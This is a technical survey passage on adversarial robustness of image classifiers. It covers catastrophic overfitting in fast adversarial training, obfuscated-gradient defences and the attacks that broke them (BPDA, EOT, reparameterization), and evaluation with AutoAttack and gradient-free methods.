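The alignment is 1 when the loss is linear in the box and near 0 when gradients at nearby points are unrelated. In a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch, around epoch 23. At the same time, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero and accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average PGD loss had never exceeded the average FGSM loss by more than 5%, so by this measure FGSM had solved the inner maximization well.

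They also reproduced the collapse in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified pixel noise. Setting this filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find filters like this in deep networks.

Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty of one minus the alignment to the training loss. It prevented the collapse in their tests up to ε = 32/255, but training took about three times as long as with plain FGSM, which cancels much of the time saved by using a single step. Two-step PGD also collapsed, but only at larger ε.

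### The collapse at a finer time scale

Most of these measurements come once per epoch, and at that resolution the collapse looks like a cliff. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at ε = 8/255 and saved the weights every 100 batches. With each checkpoint Pan also saved a moving average of the weights, updated after every batch by

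```
w̄ ← 0.9995 · w̄ + 0.0005 · w
```

where w stands for the current weights. The collapse occurred between two neighbouring checkpoints:

| Measurement | Last healthy checkpoint | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD-10 | 44% | 11% |
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Cosine between the training attack and a PGD direction | 0.82 | 0.00 |

A cosine of zero means the training attack no longer pointed even roughly towards the errors. From then on, the network was in effect training on clean images, which fits the rise in clean accuracy. The averaged weights kept 44–46% accuracy under PGD-10 throughout.

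Checking with a slightly stronger attack, PGD with three steps of 2/255, would have been even more misleading. Measured accuracy under this attack rose to 86% while PGD-10 broke the network, so a researcher using it to monitor training would have concluded that the network was becoming more robust.

Pan then retrained with more frequent measurements. The drop took about 75 batches, but the cosine had already declined from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before it. About 16% of the initially robust validation images became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median image, and these tended to be images on which the correct class had only a small lead. In a second, independently trained network, images became vulnerable in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.48.

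To find out why training does not undo the damage, Pan moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones and recomputed the training attack at each point:

```
w(α) = w̄ + α · (w − w̄),     α from 0 to 1
```

Along 12 such lines from around the time of the collapse, the training loss changed by no more than 7.5%. On the lines that ended in collapsed weights, accuracy under PGD-10 fell by 69–77% of its starting value, with most of the drop beyond α ≈ 0.6. The collapsed weights did not have a better training loss. Pan infers that the loss gradient barely pushes the weights along this direction, so they can drift out of the robust region without being pulled back.

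The flat path is good evidence that no barrier separates the two states, but the variation in loss may matter more than the figure of 7.5% suggests. Pan's training protocol smooths the labels, so the network is trained towards less than full confidence in the correct class. With smoothing of 0.4 and ten classes, a perfect network still has a loss of about 1.4 and uniform guessing gives 2.3, so 7.5% can cover roughly a sixth of the range between them. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run, accuracy on FGSM images also doubled at the collapse. That increase ought to lower the training loss and draw the weights towards the degenerate minimum. It remains unsettled whether the weights drift there or are drawn by a lower loss.

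### Resetting to the averaged weights

If the averaged weights stay robust while the current weights collapse, training can resume from the average. Pan's method measures accuracy under PGD-10 on 1,000 validation images after each epoch, and replaces the weights with their average if accuracy has fallen more than eight points below its best value. Accuracy never dipped by more than 6.5 points in healthy runs, and it fell by at least 9.6 points in the first abnormal epoch of collapsing runs.

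The reset does little for plain FGSM. Accuracy under AutoAttack ends at 38.3% because the average also drifts, only more slowly. Pan's theory assumes random drift with no preferred direction, and Pan acknowledges that plain FGSM training, which produced the flat path, violates this assumption.

The best result uses a different base method, which starts the attack from a random point and adds two penalties on the difference between the network's outputs for clean and attacked images. With the reset, four runs on CIFAR-10 averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. Multi-step PGD training with averaged weights scored 50.49% in the same benchmark and took about twice as long.

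It is hard to say how much of this is due to the reset. Two of the four runs without it collapsed, and the average was 29.1%. None of the four runs with it collapsed, but only one triggered a reset. The other three trained normally without triggering one, including a run that used the same random seed as one that had collapsed without the reset. Pan notes that small changes to the code alter which runs collapse, and that zero collapses in four runs is compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53%.

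The run that did need a reset provides stronger evidence. It finished at 50.6% with a threshold of eight points, and at 50.0% when Pan instead reset the weights at a fixed epoch. With a threshold of ten points, the reset came one epoch later and the run finished at 7.9%. Resetting the weights to their average rescued the run, provided it happened before the collapse had degraded the average.

### Triggers, concentrated gradients and step length

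Other recent explanations of the collapse focus on the perturbation or the gradient. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a network give a particular answer when the input contains a small pattern called the trigger. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, so the perturbation can carry information about that label. According to the paper, a collapsed network has learned to predict the label from the perturbation through a separate internal pathway.

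To test this, they penalized perturbations that looked alike within a class. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 16/255, FGSM training with a random start ended with 0% accuracy under PGD-10 without the penalty and 34.0% with it. They also found some weights in collapsed networks unusually far from their layer's average, and penalizing these outliers prevented the collapse in all three runs. Final accuracy under AutoAttack was modest, at 14.8% with the first penalty and 15.7% with the second.

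Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, attribute the collapse to gradients that are concentrated in a few pixel values. They measure concentration with a participation ratio:

```
PR = ( ‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂ )²
cosine between g and its sign vector = √(PR / d)
```

Here g is the gradient with respect to the image, d is the number of pixel values, ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute entries and ‖g‖₂ is the ordinary length. If k entries are equally large and the rest are zero, PR equals k. For a CIFAR-10 image with k = 300, the cosine is 0.31. FGSM still moves nearly every value by the full ε, so most of its step goes in directions that the gradient gives little information about. The proposed remedy changes the shape of the perturbation set during training so that unimportant pixels can move less when the gradient is concentrated.

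In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) varied the size of the FGSM step used to attack a collapsed network. Accuracy was high at the step size used in training and at some others, but fell sharply at sizes in between, such as 2/255. The network had learned to resist particular distances along the attack direction, an effect they call epsilon overfitting.

Their method therefore chooses the step length from the curvature of the loss. Let p be the sign of the gradient g, let H be the matrix of second derivatives, and let g′ be the gradient after a step of length α. Then

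```
L(x + αp) ≈ L(x) + α‖g‖₁ + ½α² · pᵀHp
p · g′    ≈ ‖g‖₁ + α · pᵀHp
```

If the loss curves downwards along p, the first line peaks at α* = ‖g‖₁ / (−pᵀHp). Substituting from the second line gives α* = α / (1 − p·g′/‖g‖₁). The weight update already computes almost all of g′, so estimating the curvature adds almost no computation. SORA puts a constant of 0.02 in the numerator, caps the result at 2ε, and uses it on the next batch. It then draws each pixel's step at random between zero and that length.

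SORA's gain is largest on images where other fast methods fail. On PathMNIST, a set of medical tissue images, it reached 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, compared with 0.4% for plain FGSM and 1.9% for each of the two other fast methods in the comparison. On CIFAR-10, the formula almost always gave the maximum step, so the curvature estimate rarely reduced it.

### Telling the explanations apart

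Much of the evidence fits every account. A gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy defines the collapse, so it can't be used to distinguish between causes. Misaligned gradients are nearly as uninformative, because a loss that curves within the perturbation box will produce them whether the curvature comes from a trigger, a concentrated gradient or drifting weights. Teymourian and colleagues track the cosine similarity between the gradients before and after the attack step, which began to drop about 50 batches before the FGSM and PGD accuracies visibly diverged. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's alignment measure began to drop at the same point, but it takes more computation. Either measure is therefore useful as an early warning of collapse, but doesn't prove what caused it.

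This warning sign can also fail to detect a collapse. In one of Pan's collapsed runs, the cosine between attack directions stayed at 0.85 and PGD-10 accuracy at 59% on the validation images, while AutoAttack accuracy on the test set was 7.6%. Pan suggests that the network had memorized the validation data, which is a surprising explanation because those images were held out of training.

A remedy's success is also weak evidence for the theory behind it, since remedies based on different theories all work in some settings. GradAlign prevented collapse at perturbation sizes up to 32/255 in its designers' tests, but training with it collapsed at 16/255 in all three runs by Zhao and colleagues.

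The corner experiment and SORA's ablation on PathMNIST are more informative because they change one thing at a time, and both are evidence against a lack of variety as the cause. In SORA's ablation, removing the random choice of step for each pixel lowered accuracy under PGD-10 only from 45.6% to 45.4%, while removing the curvature-based step length lowered it to 17.2%. The collapse depends mostly on whether the step overshoots the region where the gradient is valid.

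Step length also complicates the case for concentrated gradients. Mehouachi and Jabari start by observing that training collapses when each pixel may move by 8/255 but not when the whole perturbation is limited to a length of 32/255. On a CIFAR-10 image, an FGSM step of 8/255 per pixel has a total length about 14 times that 32/255 limit. Shorter steps, rather than the shape of the set of allowed perturbations, may therefore explain why training stays stable under the second limit. Comparing the two shapes at equal perturbation length would distinguish between these explanations.

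The best evidence for the backdoor account is the penalty on similar perturbations, because it targets the supposed trigger directly. But Zhao and colleagues found that perturbations for different classes differed clearly in the healthy network and overlapped almost completely in the collapsed one. One would expect the reverse if the perturbations had come to carry a strong class signal. Zhao and colleagues interpret the overlap as a sign that a separate pathway dominates the gradient, which is possible but less direct.

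Outlying weights may accompany the collapse in large networks, but Pan found that repairing a few places does not reverse it. Pan took a collapsed network and reset the parts that had changed most to their healthy values. These parts accounted for about a fifth of the total change, by the measure used to select them. Accuracy under PGD-10 rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, far below the healthy network's 40.9%. The damage was spread across many shared features, unlike in the four-filter network, where a single filter was responsible.

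The starting weights also matter. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, Zhao and Bagchi (2025) took a transformer that had already been robustly trained and adapted it to a new image collection with plain FGSM. It did not collapse at ε = 8/255, although problems appeared from 12/255 when they trained all the weights. When they trained only the final classification layer, it remained stable even at 32/255. Reaching the degenerate minimum apparently requires changing the network's features, which training only the final layer cannot do. This result doesn't decide between triggers and drift, but it does show that whether a weak attack leads to collapse can depend on which weights the outer update is allowed to change.

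## Defences that make the gradient useless

In single-step training, the weight updates gradually make the network's gradients misleading. Other defences contain a component that makes the gradient useless regardless of the weights, such as a rounding step or a random change to the image. Athalye and colleagues called this effect obfuscated gradients, because the designer has obscured the gradient, often without meaning to. They distinguished three causes and developed a countermeasure for each.

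### Defensive distillation

An early case was defensive distillation, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed. A classifier's last layer, the softmax, turns the class scores Z into probabilities. Distillation first divides the scores by a number T, the temperature:

```
probability of class i = exp(Zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(Zⱼ / T)
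```

The defender trains one network at a high temperature, then uses its output probabilities as labels to train a second network of the same size at the same temperature. The second network classifies new images at temperature 1. On one network, this cut an attack's success rate from 95% to under 0.5%. Papernot and colleagues attributed the drop to gradients shrinking by a factor of 10^30.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found a less encouraging reason for the shrinkage. The network compensates for the division by T during training by learning scores about T times larger. With T = 100, the absolute values of an image's scores added up to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 in an ordinary network. A 5-point lead for the correct class becomes a 500-point lead at test time, and the runner-up's probability drops to about 10^−217.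 In 32-bit arithmetic, that probability underflows to zero, and so does the gradient.

Carlini and Wagner divided the scores by T again before computing the gradient. This doesn't change the order of the scores, so any error the attack finds is also an error of the original network. With two smaller adjustments, their attack made the network give a chosen wrong label for 96.4% of MNIST digits, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. The same attack succeeded on 86% of digits against an undefended network, though they had tuned it for the distilled one. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), they reached 100% on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with new attacks. FGSM still failed after the division by T, and they could not explain why.

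### Shattered gradients and a substitute backward pass

A shattered gradient is one that does not exist or is wrong. Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to one of a few levels before classifying the image. A tiny change to the input usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps between levels. PGD then has no direction to follow, although a larger change could still fool the classifier.

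Athalye and colleagues' countermeasure is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence to compute the output, and replaces the troublesome component with a smooth stand-in only when computing the gradient. If the component g is meant to clean the image without altering it much, the simplest stand-in is the identity function, which returns its input:

```
defended classifier:   f(g(x)),   where g(x) ≈ x
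forward pass:          compute f(g(x)) with the real g
backward pass:         ∇ₓ f(g(x))  ≈  ∇ᵤ f(u)  at u = g(x)
```

If a component changes its input more, the attacker approximates it with another smooth function in the backward pass. The approximation makes each step slightly wrong, so BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack. The attacker still has to use the real component in the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation in both passes, the attack was many times weaker against one defence and useless against another.

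Guo and colleagues had tested five image transformations as defences on ImageNet. BPDA with the identity was enough to defeat two of them, rounding and JPEG compression. Two others, which rebuild the image from randomly chosen pixels or from patches of clean images, are random as well as non-differentiable, so the attack also had to average over the randomness. The strongest of the five had kept over 60% accuracy, and the new attacks reduced its accuracy to zero.

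A gradient can also exist everywhere and still be wrong. One detector of adversarial examples measures local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), a statistic computed from an input's distances to its nearest neighbours. The gradient of LID is computed with the current neighbours held fixed, but these change as the input moves, so following the gradient does not lower the statistic as intended. Athalye and colleagues ignored the detector and looked for inputs that the underlying classifier misclassified with high confidence. The detector accepted 97% of them as normal, compared with 98% of unmodified test images. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes strong masking in fully differentiable models, so checking that a defence has a gradient at every point is not enough to rule out masking.

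A successful BPDA attack finds a real error, but a failed one may only mean that the stand-in was poor. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) put image compressors in front of ImageNet classifiers and attacked them with exact gradients and with BPDA, using both the identity and a network trained to imitate the compressor as stand-ins. At ε = 8/255, their best attacks cut a ResNet's accuracy to 0.2% behind JPEG, 8.6% behind one learned compressor, and 21.2% behind the same compressor set to fill in realistic detail. They argue that realism, not gradient masking, explains the difference. But their attacks took ten steps by default, whereas Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000, so the 21.2% could well be too high.

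### Randomness and averaging

Some defences make a new random choice every time they classify an image. The attacker may know how the defence makes that choice but cannot know the next outcome, and the gradient for one outcome is a poor guide to the others. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) has the attacker raise the average loss over all the outcomes. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so a sample is enough to estimate it:

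```
∇ E[ L(f(t(x + δ)), y) ]  =  E[ ∇ L(f(t(x + δ)), y) ]
                          ≈  (1/k) Σᵢ ∇ L(f(tᵢ(x + δ)), y),    i = 1 … k
```

Here t is a random transformation and t₁ to tₖ are k independent draws of it. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, and averaging makes that sign much more reliable. Suppose the gradient for one pixel has a mean of 1 and normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 5. A single draw gives the correct sign 58% of the time, an average of ten draws 74%, and an average of 100 draws 98%.

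*Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) justifies a random defence by treating attack and defence as a zero-sum game, in which each player's best strategy is generally random. The method sets a random selection of the network's activations to zero, with weaker ones more likely to be chosen, and scales up the rest. The paper tests it only against an attack that takes a single gradient step.

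The game-theoretic argument requires a harder test than that. The value of a random strategy is what it achieves against the opponent's best reply to the whole mixture, and a gradient step computed from one draw is a reply only to that draw. EOT comes closer to the best reply by averaging gradients over several draws. RobustML, a public list of defences and their claims, lists the claimed accuracy as 51% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 4/255. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients per step and reduced the accuracy to 9% at almost the same ε, and to zero at twice that ε. Even when they counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong ten times out of ten, accuracy at the larger ε stayed below 10%.

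Xie and colleagues' defence randomly resizes an ImageNet photograph and pads it with zeros at a random position. They had attacked small sets of these resizing and padding patterns, and dismissed an attack on many more as "computationally impossible". The defence allows about 12,500 patterns, but EOT does not require trying them all. It reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero, again counting an attack as successful only if the image was misclassified ten times out of ten.

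Researchers still need these methods for new defences. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's "ensemble everything everywhere" shows a network noisy copies of an image at several resolutions, then combines the predictions of several layers with a sorting rule called CrossMax. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, measured its accuracy on 100 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255 as they strengthened the attack:

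| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% |
| PGD on a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax, transferred back | 32.6% |
| The same, with EOT | 27.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more samples and a margin-based loss | 11.3% |

The largest drop came from computing the attack on a copy without CrossMax, which is similar to BPDA. Fort, who co-designed the defence, found that a bug in an earlier version of the evaluation allowed perturbations ten times too large. An attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy only if its perturbations stay inside the allowed set, so Zhang and colleagues now save the attacked images and check them with a separate program.

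### Long computations and reparameterization

The third cause is the length of the computation. Some defences run an optimization loop on each image before classifying it, and computing the exact gradient means backpropagating through every step of the loop. If each of 1,000 steps multiplied the gradient by 0.9, it would shrink to about 10^−46 of its original size, too small for 32-bit arithmetic. A factor of 1.1 would make it about 10^41 times larger, which is too large.

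Two defences in Athalye and colleagues' study are meant to discard the perturbation, along with anything else that does not look like real data, before classification. PixelDefend looks near the input for the image to which a generative model assigns the highest probability, and classifies that image instead. Defense-GAN trains a generator G that turns a short list of numbers z into a picture of a digit, then searches for the z whose picture is closest to the input and classifies that picture.

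Reparameterization removes the loop from the attacker's calculation. The attacker writes the image as x = h(z), where h is differentiable and produces only images that the loop g would leave unchanged:

```
g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z
so   f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z)),   and the attacker differentiates f(h(z)) with respect to z
```

For Defense-GAN, the generator itself can serve as h. Athalye and colleagues looked for a generated digit that was close to the original image and that the classifier misread:

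```
minimize over z:   ‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z))
```

Here ℓ is low when the classifier gives a wrong answer, and c sets the weight of ℓ relative to closeness. The attack succeeded on every image, with perturbations 1.46 times as large as an undefended classifier required. It ran 50,000 steps per image, which took under a minute.

This result concerns an ideal Defense-GAN that always finds the closest generated digit. The real one searches by gradient descent and often misses. When given an image that the generator had produced exactly, it moved to a different one, and the attack failed. Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA, which fooled the real system on 45% of images. This was a partial break, and in their conference talk they offered Defense-GAN as a challenge to other attackers. The defence's success on the other 55% is hard to attribute to its principle, since a more exact version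 would have been easier to attack.

BPDA was also effective against PixelDefend, whose designers had dismissed an attack on the complete system because of vanishing gradients and the computation required. Treating the whole purification step as the identity reduced accuracy from 46% to 9%.

The same difficulty has returned with defences that clean images using diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise over many steps. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) explains that computing exact gradients through such a model takes a lot of time and memory, so attackers compute them as if the purifier were the identity. Tests commonly add EOT. *TARO* (2026), for example, reports results for 50 steps with 15 samples each. Surviving this attack is modest evidence of robustness because the attack ignores everything the purifier does to the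 gradient. *DIGN* (2026) reports that its defence, based on noise and filtering, has 75.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step BPDA attack and 75.7% under Square, an attack that uses no gradients. The Square result is reassuring because a poor gradient approximation cannot affect it, but the BPDA attack used few steps compared with the 2018 attacks.

### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues examined the nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of these defences completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partially. The table shows the six defences for which a claimed accuracy is available. The claimed accuracy for activation pruning comes from RobustML, and the others come from Athalye and colleagues.

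| Defence | Test | Claimed accuracy | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, without adversarial training | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.031 | 50% | 0% |
| Image transformations | ImageNet, limit on total length | over 60% | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10, ε ≈ 0.015 | 51% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, ε = 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
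| Defense-GAN, strongest version | MNIST, limit on total length | over 95% | 55% |

The seventh was the LID detector, which its designers had not proposed as a defence. The remaining two papers both used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce accuracy below the figure reported in either. Mądry and colleagues used PGD training. The other paper used cascade adversarial training, which adds examples computed on an earlier network, and reported only 16% accuracy at ε = 0.015.

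These failures occurred even though most of the papers devoted about half their length to evaluation, as Athalye and colleagues pointed out in their talk. Much of that effort went into attacks designed for undefended networks, or into adaptive attacks that followed the spoiled gradient.

One could object that, in "Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security", Athalye et al. often attacked a defence alone when its designers had recommended combining it with adversarial training. They conceded that they had not usually tested the combination. When they did, it added nothing for PixelDefend, and for thermometer encoding it did worse than adversarial training alone.

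### A weak attack inside the training loop

Thermometer encoding is the most instructive of the nine, because its designers used the weak attack for training as well as for testing. Buckman, Roy and colleagues, in *Thermometer Encoding*, wanted to make the network less linear, following Goodfellow and colleagues' view that linearity causes adversarial examples. They replaced each colour value x, between 0 and 1, with a row of l zeros and ones:

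```
τ(x)ₖ = 1 if x > k/l, otherwise 0,     k = 1 … l
with l = 10:   τ(0.66) = 1111110000
```

Adding 0.031 to the value 0.66 leaves this code unchanged, while adding it to 0.69 turns on a seventh position. Because the code changes only in jumps, ordinary PGD cannot differentiate through it. Buckman and colleagues designed a substitute, logit-space projected gradient ascent (LS-PGA), which searches over the discrete codes. They used seven steps of LS-PGA as the inner maximization in Mądry and colleagues' training procedure. They reported that accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest known white-box attack rose from 50.00% to 79.16%.

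Athalye and colleagues attacked the encoding with BPDA. Their stand-in replaces each jump with a ramp:

```
τ̂(x)ₖ = min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1)
τ(x)ₖ = ceil(τ̂(x)ₖ)          (ceil rounds up to a whole number)
```

The ramp for position k has slope 1 where x is above k/l and slope 0 below it. The gradient for a colour value is thus the sum of the gradients for all the positions that are already on. This is a crude guide, since for x = 0.69 it leaves out the seventh position, the only one that a small increase would change. It was still far better than LS-PGA. All the figures below are for CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031:

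| Network | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding only | LS-PGA | 50% |
| Thermometer encoding only | BPDA | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding, trained against LS-PGA | LS-PGA | 80% |
| Thermometer encoding, trained against LS-PGA | Transfer from an ordinary adversarially trained network | 67% |
| Thermometer encoding, trained against LS-PGA | BPDA | 30% |
| PGD training without the encoding | Athalye and colleagues' attacks | 47% |

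In Buckman and colleagues' own evaluation, a transfer attack that never used the network's gradients did 13 points better than LS-PGA with full access to the network. Athalye and colleagues list this pattern among five warning signs of masked gradients.

On at least half of the test images, BPDA found an adversarial example that LS-PGA had missed. Training used only the perturbations that seven steps of LS-PGA could reach, so it did not include the stronger ones that BPDA later found.

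Training with LS-PGA raised the encoded network's accuracy under BPDA from zero to 30%, presumably because many of the examples that LS-PGA found were real errors and correcting them improved accuracy on nearby inputs. But PGD training on plain images reached 47%, so adding the encoding lowered measured robustness by at least 17 points, though it had appeared to raise it by more than 30. Athalye and colleagues attribute the gap to the weak training attack. That is the most natural explanation, but the encoding itself might also make a network harder to train robustly. Training an encoded network against BPDA would separate the two explanations.

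### When a slower attack is worth something

Several of these defences made attacks slower, which their designers counted as an advantage. Athalye and colleagues reject this, arguing that if an attack takes one second on one defence and ten seconds on an equally robust one, the extra time does not make the second defence more robust. Robust accuracy does not depend on how long it takes to find an error.

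The attacks also took little time to run. Carlini and Wagner's 2016 attacks took at most a few minutes per image, and the 50,000-step attack on the ideal Defense-GAN took less than a minute. Cryptography does rely on attackers having limited computing power, but the work needed to break a good cipher grows exponentially with the length of the key, while using the cipher still takes little computation. None of the broken defences came with an argument that the attacker's work would grow this way. They multiplied it by a factor that an attacker could handle with a longer run or a faster computer.

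Slow attacks also hurt the defender. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* says an attack's running time matters because the attack might take too much computation for a real attacker, and because researchers might want to use it inside adversarial training. If a defence makes each gradient take ten times as much computation, its own adversarial training and evaluation take ten times as much too. Räber and colleagues left diffusion models out of their tests because evaluating them at scale would have taken too much computation.

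The expert time needed to break a defence also offers less protection than it once did. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could break published defences without help. The strongest group of agents, which used 2025 models, broke 87% of the defences written as exercises and 37% of the real ones.

Limits on the attacker make more sense when someone can enforce them. A company that offers a classifier over the internet can charge for queries, cap them, or look for thousands of nearly identical ones. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) reports that Square needed 2,847 queries on average and succeeded 24.3% of the time against its malware detector. An attacker with the weights, using BPDA and EOT, averaged 38 queries and succeeded 31.5% of the time. The difference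 protects a service that would notice 2,847 queries, but only against an attacker who relies on querying it that often. A transfer attack may need only one query per input.

In this setting, a designer may mislead the attacker's search on purpose. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) proposes adding a fixed bias to the scores a service returns. The defence held up under EOT because averaging repeated queries removes noise but not a fixed bias. An attacker who obtained the weights could compute the scores without the bias, so any claim of robustness has to be limited to attackers who see only scores and make no more than a stated number of queries.

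## Stronger attacks and tests for gradient masking

If an attack leaves 60% of images correctly classified, the network may be robust or the search may be poor. Uesato and colleagues call the gap between the true worst-case loss and the loss an attack finds "obscurity". A stronger attack gives only a lower bound on this gap for a weaker one. If a second attack cuts accuracy from 60% to 20%, the first one missed errors on at least 40% of the images. Evaluators therefore try to strengthen the search and look for signs that it has failed.

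### An attack that sets its own step size

Until about 2020, most researchers tested defences with PGD and chose the settings themselves, so a bad choice made the defence look more robust than it was. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) removed that choice by introducing AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with the same settings for every network.

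Two of the four use Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of PGD that adjusts its step size as it goes. Ordinary PGD keeps the step size fixed, whatever the number of steps and whether or not the loss is still rising. APGD starts with a step of 2ε, enough to cross the whole box, and reviews its progress at set points. In a run of 100 steps, the reviews come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. APGD halves the step size if either of these holds:

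- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last review raised the loss.
- APGD left the step size alone at the last review and has not found a higher loss since.

After each halving of the step size, the search restarts from the best point found so far. The large early steps explore the box, and the smaller later steps refine the best point.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 networks. With cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks. It lost mainly on networks with masked gradients, where a fixed step of 2ε worked best. The average gain was small, with APGD leaving 54.0% accuracy and the most reliable version of PGD leaving 54.8%.

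### A loss that ignores the scale of the scores

Changing the loss function made a bigger difference. If a network multiplies all its class scores by 100, its answers stay the same, but the gradient of cross-entropy can vanish. Croce and Hein's alternative is the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR), where "logits" is another word for the scores:

```
DLR(x, y) = − ( z_y − max z_i ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )
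                      i ≠ y
```

Here z_y is the score of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. Suppose the correct class scores 10 and the next two score 8 and 2. The DLR is −(10 − 8)/(10 − 2) = −0.25. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves the DLR at −0.25 but reduces the runner-up's probability from 12% to about 10^−87.

The DLR is positive only when the network's answer is wrong, so it also avoids the mismatch between loss and error that Robey and colleagues criticized. AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which replaces the runner-up in the numerator with one chosen wrong class t:

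```
targeted DLR = − ( z_y − z_t ) / ( z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2 )
```

It runs this for the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image.

Switching APGD from cross-entropy to the untargeted DLR loss lowered average accuracy from 54.0% to 48.5%. Carlini and Wagner's loss, the plain difference between scores, gave an average of 49.5%. On individual networks, it left accuracy up to 21 points higher than the DLR loss did, and never more than 5 points lower.

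### Adding two different kinds of search

The third attack, Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB), looks for the smallest change that causes an error, instead of the highest loss inside the box. It treats the lead of the correct class over a wrong class t as a linear function near the current point. With a limit on the change per pixel, the distance to the point where the lead disappears is then roughly

```
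distance ≈ ( z_y − z_t ) / ‖ ∇(z_y − z_t) ‖₁
```

FAB moves towards that point, recomputes the gradient and repeats. The attack succeeds if it ends with a misclassified input within distance ε of the original. Multiplying the scores by 100 multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by 100, so the estimate doesn't change.

The fourth attack, Square, needs no gradients. It makes random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that bring the model's scores closer to a misclassification, using up to 5,000 queries per image.

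AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of the four attacks breaks it. Four of the CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested show why this matters. Atzmon, Pang, Chan and Xiao each built one of them with colleagues, and the table gives accuracy at ε ≈ 8/255:

| Network | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | Worst of the four per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
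| Atzmon | 81.3% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| Pang | 93.5% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| Chan | 93.8% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% |
| Xiao | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

FAB found no errors on Xiao's network, while Square broke most of the images. Combining the attacks also gives a lower robust accuracy than the best single attack, because they break different images. Dividing the scores of Atzmon's network by a constant was enough to make ordinary PGD with cross-entropy much stronger, so most of the network's apparent robustness to that attack came from the size of its scores.

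For 48 of 49 networks without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. For the remaining network, the original evaluation used 180 restarts of 200 steps each, and AutoAttack's accuracy was within 0.03 points of the reported one.

For one MNIST network, a proof guarantees at least 93.32% robust accuracy and AutoAttack measured 93.96%, so AutoAttack missed errors on at most 0.64% of the images. This is a favourable case, because the network's designers trained it to make such proofs possible. Croce and Hein, who created AutoAttack, recommend it only as a minimum test for new defences.

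### Estimating the slope without gradients

Uesato and colleagues had already used a gradient-free attack to look for masking. Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) estimates the gradient from values of the loss alone:

```
v = a random vector whose entries are all +1 or −1
ĝ = [ L(x + αv) − L(x − αv) ] / (2α) · v
```

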